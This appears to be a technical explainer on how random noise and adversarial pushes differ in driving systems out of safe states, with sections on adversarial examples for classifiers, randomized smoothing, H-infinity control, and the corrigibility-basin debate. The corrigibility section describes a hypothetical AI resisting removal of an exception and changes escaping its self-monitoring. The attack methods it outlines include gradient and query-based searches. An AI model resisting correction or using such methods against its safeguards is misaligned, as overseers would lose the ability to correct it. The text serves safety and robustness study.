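A search that finds a way out proves that the escape threshold is no higher than the budget it used. If the search fails, the threshold could still be within that budget, because the search may have missed a way out. Real adversaries have the same difficulty, and many will settle for a local optimum that requires a larger budget than the true threshold. However, a defender can't count on this, because an adversary may have better methods, more time or good luck.

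For some systems, an exact search can prove that no disturbance smaller than the one found would push the system out of safe behavior. One such algorithm works on neural-network controllers that read sensors and choose from a short list of actions, such as "turn left" or "turn right". The adversary can falsify the sensor readings at every step, and the size of the disturbance is measured by the largest falsification at any step.

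The algorithm builds a tree of the situations the system could get into. For each action at each step, it uses a verification tool to calculate the smallest false reading that would make the controller choose that action. The tool is a program that can prove that no reading within a given range changes the network's choice. The search always extends the path that has needed the least falsification so far. The first path to reach an unsafe state needs the least falsification of any unsafe path, because the search would already have completed any that needed less. If somebody stops the search early, the level of falsification reached so far is still a lower bound on the threshold.

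Researchers compared the exact search with three ordinary attacks on a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The exact search found that falsifying the sensor readings by 1.6% of their range was enough to make the controller fail. An attack that trained a second neural network as the adversary first succeeded at 1.65%, but needed 2.5% to succeed in all 50 trials. The other two attacks, which used simpler rules to decide when to strike, first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%. Testing the controller with only those two would have overestimated its escape threshold by a factor of more than eight.

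The exact search also shows the advantage of disturbing the system repeatedly. On this controller and three others, including one that steers aircraft away from collisions, the smallest disturbances that caused failure all involved false readings at more than one step. In the collision-avoidance system, most of them involved false readings at more than three-quarters of the steps.

But the guarantee covers only one starting state and a limited number of steps (15 for the cart), and it requires a verification tool that can handle the network. The tree also grows quickly with the number of actions and steps. A language model has tens of thousands of options for each word, so a search like this over whole conversations is far from feasible.

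### When noise and the adversary take different routes

The match between random escapes and the cheapest attack depends on several conditions, and real systems often break them. One is that the noise is equally strong in all directions. If it isn't, Yuan and colleagues write the noise term as √ε σ dW, where the matrix σ describes its strength in each direction, and the action becomes

S = ½ ∫ |σ⁻¹(dx/dt − b)|² dt

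A push in a direction with little noise adds more to the action than an equal push in a noisier direction. For example, suppose a system has one exit that takes an energy of 0.5 to reach and another that takes 0.2, but the noise toward the second exit is only a third as strong. The second exit's action is then 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, compared with 0.5 for the first, so nearly all random escapes use the first. An adversary who can push equally well in any direction would pick the second. A defender relying on years of records of random failures would therefore expect the attack at the wrong exit.

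The noise may also be too strong for the theory to apply, even when escapes are extremely rare. In *Saddle avoidance of noise-induced transitions in multiscale systems*, Börner, Deeley and colleagues (2023) simulated a simple two-variable model of a nerve cell. They made the noise so weak that the wait for an escape was about 100,000 times as long as the escape. Escapes followed the minimum-action path over the saddle when the two variables changed at similar speeds, but crossed the boundary well away from the saddle when one variable was at least ten times faster. The quasipotential near the saddle was so flat that crossing elsewhere took very little extra action.

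But the mean escape time still grew exponentially with V, as the theory predicts. V can therefore give a good idea of how rare escapes are even when they don't happen along the minimum-action path. Börner and colleagues predicted the random paths much better by adding a correction to the action, (ε/2) ∫ ∇·b dt, which penalizes routes through places where the drift spreads nearby states apart. This penalty doesn't apply to an adversary who steers the system precisely, so their minimum-action path still goes over the saddle.

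Noise that comes in large jumps behaves more like an adversary with a single kick. *Lévy-noise versus Gaussian-noise-induced Transitions in the Ghil-Sellers Energy Balance Model* (Lucarini, Serdukova and Margazoglou, 2021) compared two kinds of random variation in sunlight in a simple climate model with two stable states, today's warm climate and an ice-covered planet. Under weak Gaussian noise, many small pushes in the same direction moved the climate through a saddle on the boundary between the two states. Under Lévy noise, in which huge jumps are much more common, the climate switched in a single jump across the part of the boundary closest to where it started.

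The waiting times also differed. Under one type of Lévy noise they tested, halving the size of the noise made the average wait about 2.8 times as long. In the double well, halving the size of bell-curve noise from its level at ε = 0.1 makes the average wait more than three million times as long. A high barrier therefore protects a basin well against bell-curve noise, but if the boundary is nearby, the basin is still poorly protected against rare, large shocks, whether random or deliberate.

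Finally, the adversary may be limited by something other than energy. Someone attacking a language model is usually limited by queries, training steps or the risk of getting caught. A push twice as large takes four times the energy, but it may not require more queries or training steps or add any risk, as when a damaging prompt is no longer than a harmless one. Then V still describes escapes under weak noise, but the defender has to work out the escape threshold separately, using the limits the attacker faces.

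## Random and chosen directions in many dimensions

In the double well, half of all random pushes point toward the basin boundary. In a space with a million dimensions, nearly every random push is almost parallel to any given stretch of the boundary, so it makes little progress toward it. An adversary who knows the right direction can aim the whole push at the boundary, however many dimensions there are.

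### A flat boundary

Suppose a system rests at a distance r from a flat boundary in a space of d dimensions, and a single burst of noise shifts each coordinate by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the shift perpendicular to the boundary can carry the system across. For bell-curve noise, this part has standard deviation σ whatever the boundary's tilt, so

probability of crossing = Φ(−r/σ)

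where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, but it does affect the length of the noise. The squares of the d shifts add up to about dσ², so the noise typically has length σ√d.

With r = 5σ and a million dimensions, the noise is about 1,000σ long, 200 times the distance to the boundary, but it crosses the boundary only about 3 times in 10 million. An adversary can cross every time with a push just over 5σ long, aimed straight at the boundary.

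Whether extra dimensions make noise less dangerous depends on what stays fixed as they are added. In the second and third columns below, it is the noise in each coordinate, while in the last column it is the total length of the noise, so each coordinate's share shrinks.

| Dimensions | Typical length of noise with σ = r/5 | Chance that it crosses | Chance of crossing for noise of typical length 10r |
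|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2r | 3 in 10 million | 16% |
| 1,000 | 6.3r | 3 in 10 million | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 20r | 3 in 10 million | 8 in 10²⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 200r | 3 in 10 million | less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ |

The adversary needs a push of length r in every row.

Much of the research on this gap concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to a category. A classifier's decision boundary is where the assigned category changes. Crossing it has the same geometry as crossing a basin boundary, although it is not strictly a basin boundary because nothing pulls a disturbed picture back to its original state.

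*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat, withstand random noise better than adversarial pushes by a factor proportional to √d. Its example uses pictures that each contain a single vertical or horizontal line. The pictures with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter overall, so a linear classifier can sort the pictures perfectly by adding up the brightness of their pixels, without using the direction of the line.

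Suppose each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, the line has a brightness of about 1, and the background is 0.01 above or below zero. An adversary can change the answer by darkening or brightening every pixel by just over 0.01, which nobody would notice. Random speckle with a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel would be plainly visible, but it would change the answer only about 3 times in 10 million because its effects on the total mostly cancel.

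### Choosing among a few directions

An adversary may have some choice of direction without having a free choice. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much a limited choice is worth. They draw m random directions and let the adversary combine these in any proportions, which gives a random m-dimensional subspace to search. If r is the length of the shortest push in the whole space that changes the classifier's answer, then for a flat boundary

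shortest successful push within the subspace ≈ √(d/m) × r

The adversary can use only the part of the perpendicular direction that lies inside the subspace. A random m-dimensional subspace contains on average m/d of that direction's squared length, or about √(m/d) of its length, so the push has to be longer to compensate.

When m = 1, the adversary can choose only how far to move, forward or backward, along a single random line. In a million dimensions, that line typically meets the boundary at a distance of around 1,000r. The distance falls to about 100r when the adversary can combine 100 random directions, and to 10r with 10,000 directions, which is 1% of the total.

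Even a small choice of directions therefore lets an adversary overcome most of the protection that high dimension gives against noise. If a defender removes 99% of the adversary's directions without knowing which ones matter, the push needed to leave safe behavior becomes only ten times as long. If the defender had estimated the threshold from tests along single random lines, the actual threshold would be about a hundredth of that estimate.

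The formula is quite precise when m is large. In Fawzi and colleagues' example settings, the constants are within about 15% of 1 once m reaches 250. For a single line, the formula only bounds the distance to the boundary between about 0.3 and 33 times √d × r, because some random lines run much closer to parallel with the boundary than others.

Fawzi and colleagues also built a subspace out of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes in a picture. There were 228 times as many dimensions as directions to combine, so the formula gives a push about 15 times the minimum. The best combination was invisible to the eye and made a network classify the picture as a pineapple. (These directions weren't strictly random, so the theorem doesn't quite cover this case.)

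An adversary still has to find a good direction, but this is often easy. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin explain in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that someone with access to a network's internals can use its gradient, which lists how strongly each coordinate affects the output. A procedure much like an ordinary training step calculates the whole list at once. Without that access, an attacker can nudge the input and watch how the output changes, or build a substitute network and attack that, since a disturbance that fools one network often fools others.

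An attacker needs about a million queries to nudge a million coordinates one at a time. The attacker can instead nudge the input along 10,000 random directions and find the best combination of them. If the boundary is flat, the push needed to cross it is then only about ten times the minimum length. Each hundredfold reduction in queries makes the push ten times longer. This assumes that the attacker can see a numerical score, since a yes-or-no answer gives much less information about each direction.

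The gap also appears when the budget limits the change to each coordinate rather than the overall length of the push. An adversary can move each of the d coordinates in its harmful direction, so the total effect grows in proportion to d, while random moves of the same size partly cancel and their total effect grows only in proportion to √d.

High dimension can also bring the boundary closer. Bastounis and colleagues consider points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, with the northern hemisphere in one category and the southern in the other. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. With a million dimensions, at least 99.9% of the points lie within 0.032 of the plane through the equator, so even a perfect classifier is easy to fool at nearly every point. But real data are not spread evenly over a sphere, so real boundaries may be farther away.

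### How flat the boundary has to be

A line in a random direction runs a long way sideways before it meets a flat boundary, so the factor √d depends on the boundary's shape far from the starting point. Suppose the safe region is instead a ball of radius 5σ around the resting state. An adversary still needs a push of length 5σ, but a push of that length in any direction now reaches the boundary. In a million dimensions, noise of length 1,000σ would almost always push the system out of the ball. The same noise crossed the flat boundary 3 times in 10 million, although that boundary was also 5σ away at its nearest point.

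Fawzi and colleagues therefore limit how sharply the boundary may curve. At each point on it, they fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball, taken over all points and both sides. A flat boundary has κ = 0. Their theorem for curved boundaries requires

κ ≤ 0.2m/(ζrd)

where ζ is a correction factor that is at least 1 and close to 1 when m is large. The balls must therefore have a radius of at least 5ζrd/m.

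The ratio d/m appears because a push in the subspace meets the boundary roughly r√(d/m) to the side. Over that distance, a sphere of radius 5rd/m bends away from a flat surface by about a tenth of r, too little to change the result much. The radius has to be about 500r for an adversary who can choose a direction within 1% of the dimensions, and more than 5 million times r for a single random line in a million dimensions, so the condition is strictest for pure noise.

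They tested the formula on four image networks, one trained on handwritten digits, one on small color photographs and two on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For 1,000 pictures per network, they searched for the shortest push that changed the network's answer, both in the whole space and in a random subspace. When the subspace had a quarter of the dimensions, the average ratio of the two lengths was within about 1% of √(d/m). When it had 1% of them, the average ratio was 4% to 10% above the formula's value, so an adversary confined to the subspace needed pushes about 10.4 to 11 times as long as the shortest in the whole space.

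This is good evidence for the factor of ten but weaker evidence about single random lines, which the main comparison left out. Fawzi and colleagues also could not measure κ directly in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except at corners where the regions of different categories met. The theorem allows such corners because it restricts only the boundary between each pair of categories.

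### Why tests with noise miss the weak directions

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured how often random testing would have revealed an adversarial weakness. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of categories from three collections of small pictures: photographs (CIFAR-10), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They also tested two existing networks on ImageNet. For each picture, they searched for a short adversarial push that changed the network's answer. When they found one, they tried 2,000 random pushes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times its length.

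| Pictures | Share that an adversary could flip | Of these, flipped by any random push up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| GTSRB | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

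A tester who tried 2,000 random pushes, each up to twice the length of the adversary's, would have missed the weakness in more than 99% of the vulnerable pictures. In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, training with added noise left the networks nearly as easy to attack and made them much less accurate.

Sutton and colleagues explain these results with a theorem about a flat boundary at distance r. If a tester draws random points from a ball of radius L around the starting state, the chance that any one of them lies across the boundary is at most

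½(1 − r²/L²)^(d/2)

For fixed r and L, this falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so a random push from a ball of radius 10r has at most about a 1 in 10 million chance of crossing a flat boundary. Two thousand such pushes should flip no more than about 0.02% of the vulnerable pictures, but the measured share was 41%. Either the boundaries curve toward many of the pictures, or the search often missed a much shorter adversarial push. Noise testing therefore found far more weaknesses than the flat model predicts, but it still missed most of the weaknesses at five times the adversary's length.

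Sutton and colleagues analyzed a case where the theorem's pessimistic conclusion does not hold. Two categories of data fill the two halves of a ball. The halves touch, and the decision boundary runs along their flat faces. When the number of dimensions d is large, nearly all the points in each half lie very close to the flat face, at a typical distance proportional to 1/√d. The component of a random push toward the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so noise flips the classification of a steady share of the points however large d becomes. If even a small fixed gap separates the halves, the noise eventually becomes too weak in that direction to cross it as d grows. A system can therefore pass noise tests because of a safety margin that an adversary could still easily cross.

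### A worst-case guarantee from random noise

Noise can still provide a guarantee against an adversary if the operator adds it every time the system runs. Sutton and colleagues cite a 2019 version of this method, called randomized smoothing, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. The operator adds Gaussian noise to the state before each run, or runs many noisy copies and takes a majority vote. The state could be a picture or, in principle, the weights of a language model.

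Let p be the probability that the system behaves safely when it runs with this noise. Suppose an adversary moves the state by a distance δ in any direction, without knowing what noise the operator will then add. The theorem gives

probability of safe behavior after the push ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09. A system that behaves safely 99.9% of the time under noise will still do so at least 98.2% of the time after a push of length σ, 86% after 2σ and 54% after 3σ. A majority vote over enough copies therefore stays safe against any push shorter than 3.09σ.

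The proof is to find the arrangement of safe and unsafe states that most helps the adversary. The push moves the center of the cloud of noisy states. States far along the direction of the push become more likely, those far behind become less likely, and the ratio between the new and old probabilities depends only on how far along that direction a state lies. The unsafe states have a total probability of 1 − p before the push. Their probability increases most if they occupy everything beyond a certain distance in that direction, so the worst possible boundary is flat and perpendicular to the push.

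The calculation for a flat boundary then finishes the proof. If the boundary lies at distance r, then p = Φ(r/σ), so r = σΦ⁻¹(p). A push of length δ toward the boundary reduces the distance to r − δ, and the probability of safe behavior becomes Φ((r − δ)/σ), which is the bound in the theorem. For any other arrangement of safe and unsafe states with the same p, the probability of safe behavior after the push is at least this high.

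The guarantee covers only the system with the noise added, so it doesn't hold if engineers measure p in testing and then switch the noise off in service. Suppose a tiny pocket of unsafe states lies next to the resting state. Noise almost never moves the state into it, so p is nearly 1 and the bound looks excellent. But with the noise off, an adversary can push the system into the pocket. With the noise on, the same push does little harm, because the noise scatters the state away from the pocket.

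The guaranteed distance is also short compared with the noise. In a million dimensions, the noise has a length of about 1,000σ, but the bound for p = 99.9% is only 3.09σ. No proof could guarantee a longer distance from p and σ alone, because a flat boundary 3.09σ away would give exactly this p, and an adversary could cross it with a push of that length. The noise is long because it acts in a million directions at once, but along the adversary's direction it is only about σ. For the bound to cover pushes of length 1, the system has to work 99.9% of the time under noise about 324 units long.

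If σ stays fixed as the dimension d grows, the number of samples needed to estimate p does not depend on d. Sutton and colleagues object that such methods need a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, but their theorem keeps the total length of the noise fixed instead. After 1,000 noisy runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident of a guaranteed distance of about 2.7σ. The distance rises to 4.0σ after 100,000 such runs and 5.0σ after ten million, while 8σ would take about five quadrillion. Extra dimensions still make the task harder, because noise with a fixed σ gets longer as d increases and the system has to function under it. Sutton and colleagues found that networks lost accuracy when trained with noise, which suggests that this can be a serious problem.

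### Counting dimensions in the corrigibility debate

AI safety researchers have argued about whether high dimensionality undermines Christiano's claim that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. A skeptic can split the claim into many conditions, one for each dimension, requiring that something pull the AI back if it drifts away from corrigibility along that dimension. Each extra condition makes the whole claim less likely. If there were a million dimensions and each independently had a 99.999% chance of meeting its condition, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 22,000.

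Defenders of the claim reply that almost any statement could be split up in this way, including that AI is dangerous. They also say the conditions are not independent, because a single cause can make a million of them true together. For example, training a network to predict text reduces its errors along all its dimensions at once. Skeptics accept this example, but point out that training works this way because a program can measure prediction errors, and nobody has a comparable measure of corrigibility. The pull back toward corrigibility would have to come largely from the AI monitoring itself, and some changes might escape the monitoring, weaken it or distort the AI's idea of corrigibility.

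One skeptic imagines an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to drive Amazonian frogs to extinction. It would act corrigibly in almost every situation, so it might seem more than 99.9% corrigible, but it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. In geometric terms, the boundary of the basin could be very close in the direction of that exception and far away in most others.

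Another reply is that the claim concerned small random edits to a network's weights, and that nobody should expect an AI to stay corrigible under training that rewards something else. For a single random edit, the geometry supports this reply. Suppose there are a million dangerous boundaries, one for each dimension, all 5σ away. A random edit crosses at least one of them about 25% of the time. At 6σ, the figure drops to 0.1%, so a slightly larger margin offsets the large number of boundaries. If an adversary chooses the edit, only the distance to the nearest boundary matters, and the skeptic is right that every direction has to be safe.

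The skeptic's list also matters more when random edits are repeated. Suppose one direction is like the flat interval, with no restoring force and a boundary 5σ away on either side. The AI then crosses one of those boundaries after about 30 edits on average, however strong the restoring force is in the other directions.

Real changes to an AI are probably neither random nor adversarial. Some defenders argue that likely changes occupy relatively few dimensions, because most possible changes to a working AI would make it worse, and that the basin has to be stable only along those few. Skeptics answer that every insight an AI might have in its lifetime is a different change. Even if the defenders are right about the number of dimensions, the factor √(d/m) limits how reassuring this is. If the process that selects changes happens to favor less corrigible ones, selecting within just 1% of the dimensions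 can bring the boundary within ten times its minimum distance.

Counting directions is even less informative about changes the AI chooses for itself. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, but most glasses in a house are intact because people know how to handle them. An AI that understands itself and wants to stay corrigible might avoid harmful changes in the same way. Skeptics doubt it could always do this, because it can't know how a new idea will affect its goals until it has had the idea, and by then it may no longer want to change them back.

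## What H-infinity control guarantees

A continuing disturbance can build on a system's own motion, as the person on deck does by shifting their weight in time with the boat's roll. Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs systems to withstand disturbances nobody can describe in advance. In its standard setup, the plant is the system engineers want to control, such as an aircraft. The controller reads measurements from the plant and adjusts the plant's inputs. The disturbance w(t) is everything that pushes on the plant from outside. The output z(t) collects the quantities that should stay small, such as the aircraft's distance from its course and the effort used for corrections.

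Engineers want a guarantee of this form, for every disturbance and every time T:

∫₀ᵀ |z|² dt ≤ γ² ∫₀ᵀ |w|² dt + β

The output energy is at most γ² times the disturbance energy, plus a constant β that depends only on the starting state and is zero if the system starts at rest. The number γ is the gain. (Energy here means the full integral of the squared push, which is twice the quantity that defines the action.)

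The H-infinity guarantee does not depend on the statistics of the disturbance, as Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000) point out in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*. It covers random noise, a steady wind, and an adversary who chooses each push based on the current state. An escape rate, in contrast, holds only for the noise distribution used to calculate it.

### Typical and worst-case amplification

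In a stable linear system, the responses to separate disturbances simply add up. A sine wave in the disturbance eventually produces a sine wave of the same frequency in the output, multiplied by some factor |G(jω)| that depends on the frequency ω. Doyle, Glover and Khargonekar (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, define two overall measures of this amplification. For a system with one disturbance and one output, they are

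H2 norm = √( (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω)|² dω )

H-infinity norm = the largest value of |G(jω)| over all frequencies

The H2 norm is the root-mean-square output when the disturbance is white noise, which contains all frequencies equally. The H-infinity norm is the smallest γ for which the guarantee holds, so its square is the largest possible ratio of output energy to disturbance energy.

A boat rolling through small angles behaves roughly like the oscillator x″ + 2ζx′ + x = w, where x is the angle, w is the disturbance, and ζ is the damping, or how quickly the rolling dies away. Engineers write this system as 1/(s² + 2ζs + 1), whose magnitude at s = jω is the amplification at frequency ω. The system's H2 norm is 1/(2√ζ), and its H-infinity norm is 1/(2ζ√(1 − ζ²)) when ζ is below about 0.7.

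| Damping ζ | H2 norm | H-infinity norm | Frequency of the worst sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.15 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 2.24 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

Cutting the damping by a factor of ten makes the typical response to white noise about three times as large, but the worst-case response nearly nine times as large. Testing only with noise would therefore miss much of the deterioration that an adversary could exploit.

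The worst disturbance is a sine wave at the resonant frequency, where each push arrives in time to add to the last. At ζ = 0.05, a boat that starts at rest takes time to reach the full factor of ten. After three cycles, its swing is about six times what the same push would produce if held steady. A disturbance with finite energy can get arbitrarily close to the factor of ten if the sine wave continues for long enough before stopping.

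White noise rarely resembles this sine wave. If the noise has its power spread evenly over all frequencies up to 10, only about 1% of that power lies in the narrow band around the resonance, and the root-mean-square output is about 1.25 times the root-mean-square input. A resonant sine wave with the same power produces an output eight times as large as the noise does.

### From Gaussian noise to the worst case

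In the 1960s, control theorists mostly designed against random noise. Their main method was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which minimizes the average squared output of a linear plant under Gaussian noise. This is equivalent to minimizing an H2 norm. An LQG controller uses a filter to estimate the plant's state from noisy measurements, then applies a feedback rule that treats the estimate as exact.

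If a controller can measure the whole state directly, the corresponding design has a large stability margin. With a single input, the system stays stable even if the actuator, the device that applies the controller's commands, is only a little over half as strong as modeled, or stronger by any amount. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no stability margin is guaranteed once the filter is included.

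Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables and one actuator. Let q be the weight that the design places on errors in the state, and σ the strength of the noise it assumes. The system becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than the model assumes by more than a fraction

1 / [(2 + √(4 + q)) × (2 + √(4 + σ))]

This fraction is always less than 1/16, or 6.25%. With q and σ both equal to 1,000, it is about 0.09%, so an actuator 0.1% too strong makes the system unstable. Engineers had often raised q or σ in the hope of making their designs less sensitive. Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each LQG controller, not that every one is fragile.

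Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, objected to designing for one kind of noise for a different reason, which is that engineers often know only that a disturbance belongs to some set. An audio system, for example, may have to handle a narrow-band signal anywhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz. Treating this as a single signal spread over the whole range would be a mistake for the same reason that white noise is a poor test of the lightly damped oscillator. Zames proposed minimizing the largest amplification over the set, an approach that became H-infinity control.

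He also showed that the largest amplification over *all* frequencies is useless as a target on its own. No physical controller can react instantly, so very fast disturbances reach the output almost unchanged, and the largest amplification cannot be less than 1. A stable plant already achieves 1 with no controller. The designer therefore has to weight the frequencies so that the controller most strongly reduces the disturbances that matter.

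Early methods were cumbersome and often produced very complicated controllers. Doyle and colleagues' 1989 paper replaced them with a fairly simple test. An engineer picks a value of γ and solves two matrix Riccati equations, one for control and one for estimating the state. A controller with a gain below γ exists if and only if both equations have suitable solutions and their product is small enough compared with γ². The engineer then lowers γ until the test fails. The resulting controller needs no more internal variables than the plant model, and it approaches the H2 controller as γ goes to infinity.

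### A game between controller and disturbance

One can also treat the problem as a game in which an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance. The controller tries to minimize

∫ (|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt

and the opponent tries to maximize it. The opponent gains from output energy but has to pay γ² for each unit of disturbance energy. If the controller can keep this total from growing without limit, the guarantee holds with gain γ.

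According to *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008), researchers saw in the 1960s that game theory was relevant to robust control. But the theory of games that unfold over time was still at an early stage, and these first attempts did not lead to general methods for building controllers. The game underlying H∞ control also arises as the weak-noise limit of risk-sensitive control, a way of designing against random noise.

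A simple case is a particle on flat ground, which moves according to dx/dt = u + w, where u is the controller's push. The particle has no restoring force of its own, so the controller has to supply one. Let the output consist of the position x and the effort u, so that |z|² = x² + u². For any γ greater than 1, define X = γ/√(γ² − 1). Then, by multiplying out the squares, one can check that

x² + u² − γ²w² = (u + Xx)² − γ²(w − Xx/γ²)² − d(Xx²)/dt

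The controller can make the first square zero by choosing u = −Xx. The second square has a minus sign in front of it, so it can only reduce the total. Integrating over time therefore gives

∫ (x² + u²) dt ≤ γ² ∫ w² dt + X·x(0)² − X·x(T)²

This is the guarantee, with β = X·x(0)². The proof holds for any w, including one that depends on the particle's position.

The opponent's best push is w = Xx/γ², which makes the second square zero as well. At γ = 1.25, the controller pushes the particle back with 1.67x while the opponent pushes it away with 1.07x. No controller can guarantee a gain below 1, because the opponent could apply a steady push for a long time, and the controller would have to match it with an equal and opposite effort to stop the particle from drifting away.

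### Errors in the model

A gain guarantee also protects against some errors in the model of the plant. Suppose the model of the boat leaves out the water sloshing in its hull. The boat's roll moves the water, and the water pushes on the boat, so the two form a feedback loop.

Let the boat have gain γ₁ and the water gain γ₂, and write ‖·‖ for the square root of a signal's energy. If the waves outside supply a push v and both parts start at rest, the size of the roll z satisfies

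‖z‖ ≤ γ₁(‖v‖ + γ₂‖z‖), and therefore ‖z‖ ≤ γ₁‖v‖ / (1 − γ₁γ₂) if γ₁γ₂ < 1

By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if the product of the two gains is less than 1. Dupuis and colleagues prove a version for systems that also contain random noise. The theorem requires only a limit on how strongly the water responds, not knowledge of how it moves.

At ζ = 0.5, the boat tolerates any sloshing with a gain below 0.87, and at ζ = 0.05 the limit drops to 0.1. Some kinds of sloshing make the boat unstable as soon as they exceed this limit, for instance if the water's push is proportional to the roll but arrives about three-quarters of a cycle late. If the push arrived without delay, the boat would stay stable up to a gain of 1. The theorem's limit has to hold for the worst delay, so an engineer who knows the real delay is short may find it ten times too strict.

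### From a gain to a safe energy budget

The quantity Xx² in the particle example can grow only if the disturbance adds energy. *Dissipative Systems Theory* (van der Schaft, 2017) calls a function like this a storage function. Its later value can't exceed its earlier value plus whatever came in from outside.

A storage function turns a gain bound into a limit on how far a disturbance can move the state. Seiler, Balas and colleagues (2009), in *Analytical Validation Tools for Safety Critical Systems*, give the argument for systems that need not be linear. Suppose a function Q(x) is zero at the attractor, is never negative, and satisfies

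dQ/dt ≤ |w|² − |z|²/γ² wherever Q(x) ≤ R²

If the system starts at the attractor and the total disturbance energy is at most R², integrating this inequality shows that Q never exceeds R². The state therefore stays in the region around the attractor where Q(x) ≤ R², and the inequality continues to hold. The same integral shows that the output energy is at most γ² times the disturbance energy.

If this region lies inside the basin, no disturbance with energy R² or less can drive the system out, even one chosen by an adversary. The storage function therefore gives a lower bound on the minimum energy needed to escape, and any successful attack gives an upper bound.

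In the double well, one can drop the requirement on the output and take Q to be four times the height above the valley floor. Q then reaches 1 at the hilltop, so every disturbance with energy below 1 is safe. The action includes a factor of ½, so an energy of 1 corresponds to the action threshold of 0.5 found earlier, and the lower limit is exact here.

The concept of required supply explains the agreement in general. Van der Schaft defines the required supply of a state as the least outside supply that can bring the system there from a given starting state. It is the largest storage function that is zero at the starting state. If the supply is half the squared push, the required supply from the attractor is the quasipotential. The quasipotential, which sets the escape rate under weak noise, is therefore also the best storage function for proving that a system withstands a given energy budget.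 An engineer doesn't have to find it exactly, because any smaller storage function also gives a valid but lower budget.

The budget is smaller if the engineer also limits the output. Suppose the output is the particle's distance from the valley floor, and the engineer wants the output energy to be at most the disturbance energy (γ = 1). Even with the best storage function, the engineer can then prove both this gain and the particle's safety only for budgets up to about 0.15 in the same units, less than a third of the escape threshold.

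### Why a linear gain holds only locally

Engineers often calculate gains from a linear approximation to the system near its attractor. A stable linear system returns to rest from any starting point, so it has no basin boundary to cross. Doubling the disturbance doubles the response, so the gain is the same for disturbances of any size.

The linear approximation of the double well near x = 1 is dy/dt = −2y + w, where y is the distance from the valley floor. Its gain is 0.5, so it predicts that a steady push of 0.1 moves the particle by 0.05, close to the actual 0.054. For a steady push of 0.4 it predicts a movement of 0.2, but the particle actually goes over the hilltop. The linear model also overestimates the energy needed to reach the hilltop by a factor of four, at 2 instead of 0.5.

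If a system has more than one basin of attraction, no finite gain can hold for disturbances of every size. A disturbance with finite energy can push the system into another basin, where it stays. If the output measures distance from the safe attractor, the output then never returns to zero, and its energy grows without limit while the disturbance energy stays fixed. A useful gain for such a system needs a stated limit on disturbance energy.

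Hilborne and Lanzon (2022), in *On Local Input-Output Stability of Nonlinear Feedback Systems via Local Graph Separation*, build this restriction into the definition of stability by requiring the system to stay bounded only when the input's size is below some number M. They also derive a small-gain condition for this case. Cao, LoCicero and colleagues (2025), in *L2-Suboptimal Control for Nonlinear Systems via Convex Optimization*, aim to design controllers that keep the local gain low, using storage functions pieced together from flat segments.

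Finding a storage function is the hard part. Seiler and colleagues consider systems whose equations are polynomials and search for a storage function that is also a polynomial. It is difficult to check directly that the required expressions are never negative, so they require each expression to be a sum of squares. This condition guarantees that the expression is never negative, and standard software can check it. Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so the search can miss valid storage functions.

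They tried the method on an adaptive controller, which adjusts its own feedback while it runs. Even though the system had only four state variables, they found a significant gap between the gain they could prove and the worst gain they could find by searching for damaging disturbances. They wrote that the method needed much more work before it could handle systems with more than about eight state variables. Aircraft engineers at the time relied on linear analysis at many separate flight conditions, followed by simulations of the full nonlinear system.

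### The cost of preparing for the worst

Critics often call H-infinity control too conservative because it reduces ordinary performance to protect against disturbances that may never occur. The particle on flat ground shows how large this reduction can be. Each row of the table uses the controller u = −Xx for a different value of γ.

| Gain γ that the engineer asks for | Controller | H-infinity norm achieved | H2 norm |
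|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | u = −x | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | u = −1.67x | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 1.1 | u = −2.40x | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| 1.01 | u = −7.12x | 1.01 | 1.91 |

The first controller is the best one against white noise. Designing for a gain of 1.25 reduces the worst case by 18% and increases the typical response to noise by only 6%. Designing for 1.01 nearly doubles the response to noise, because the controller reacts very strongly to every small disturbance. In this example, most of the worst-case improvement therefore requires only a small increase in the response to noise, and the criticism applies mainly to designs that set γ close to its minimum.

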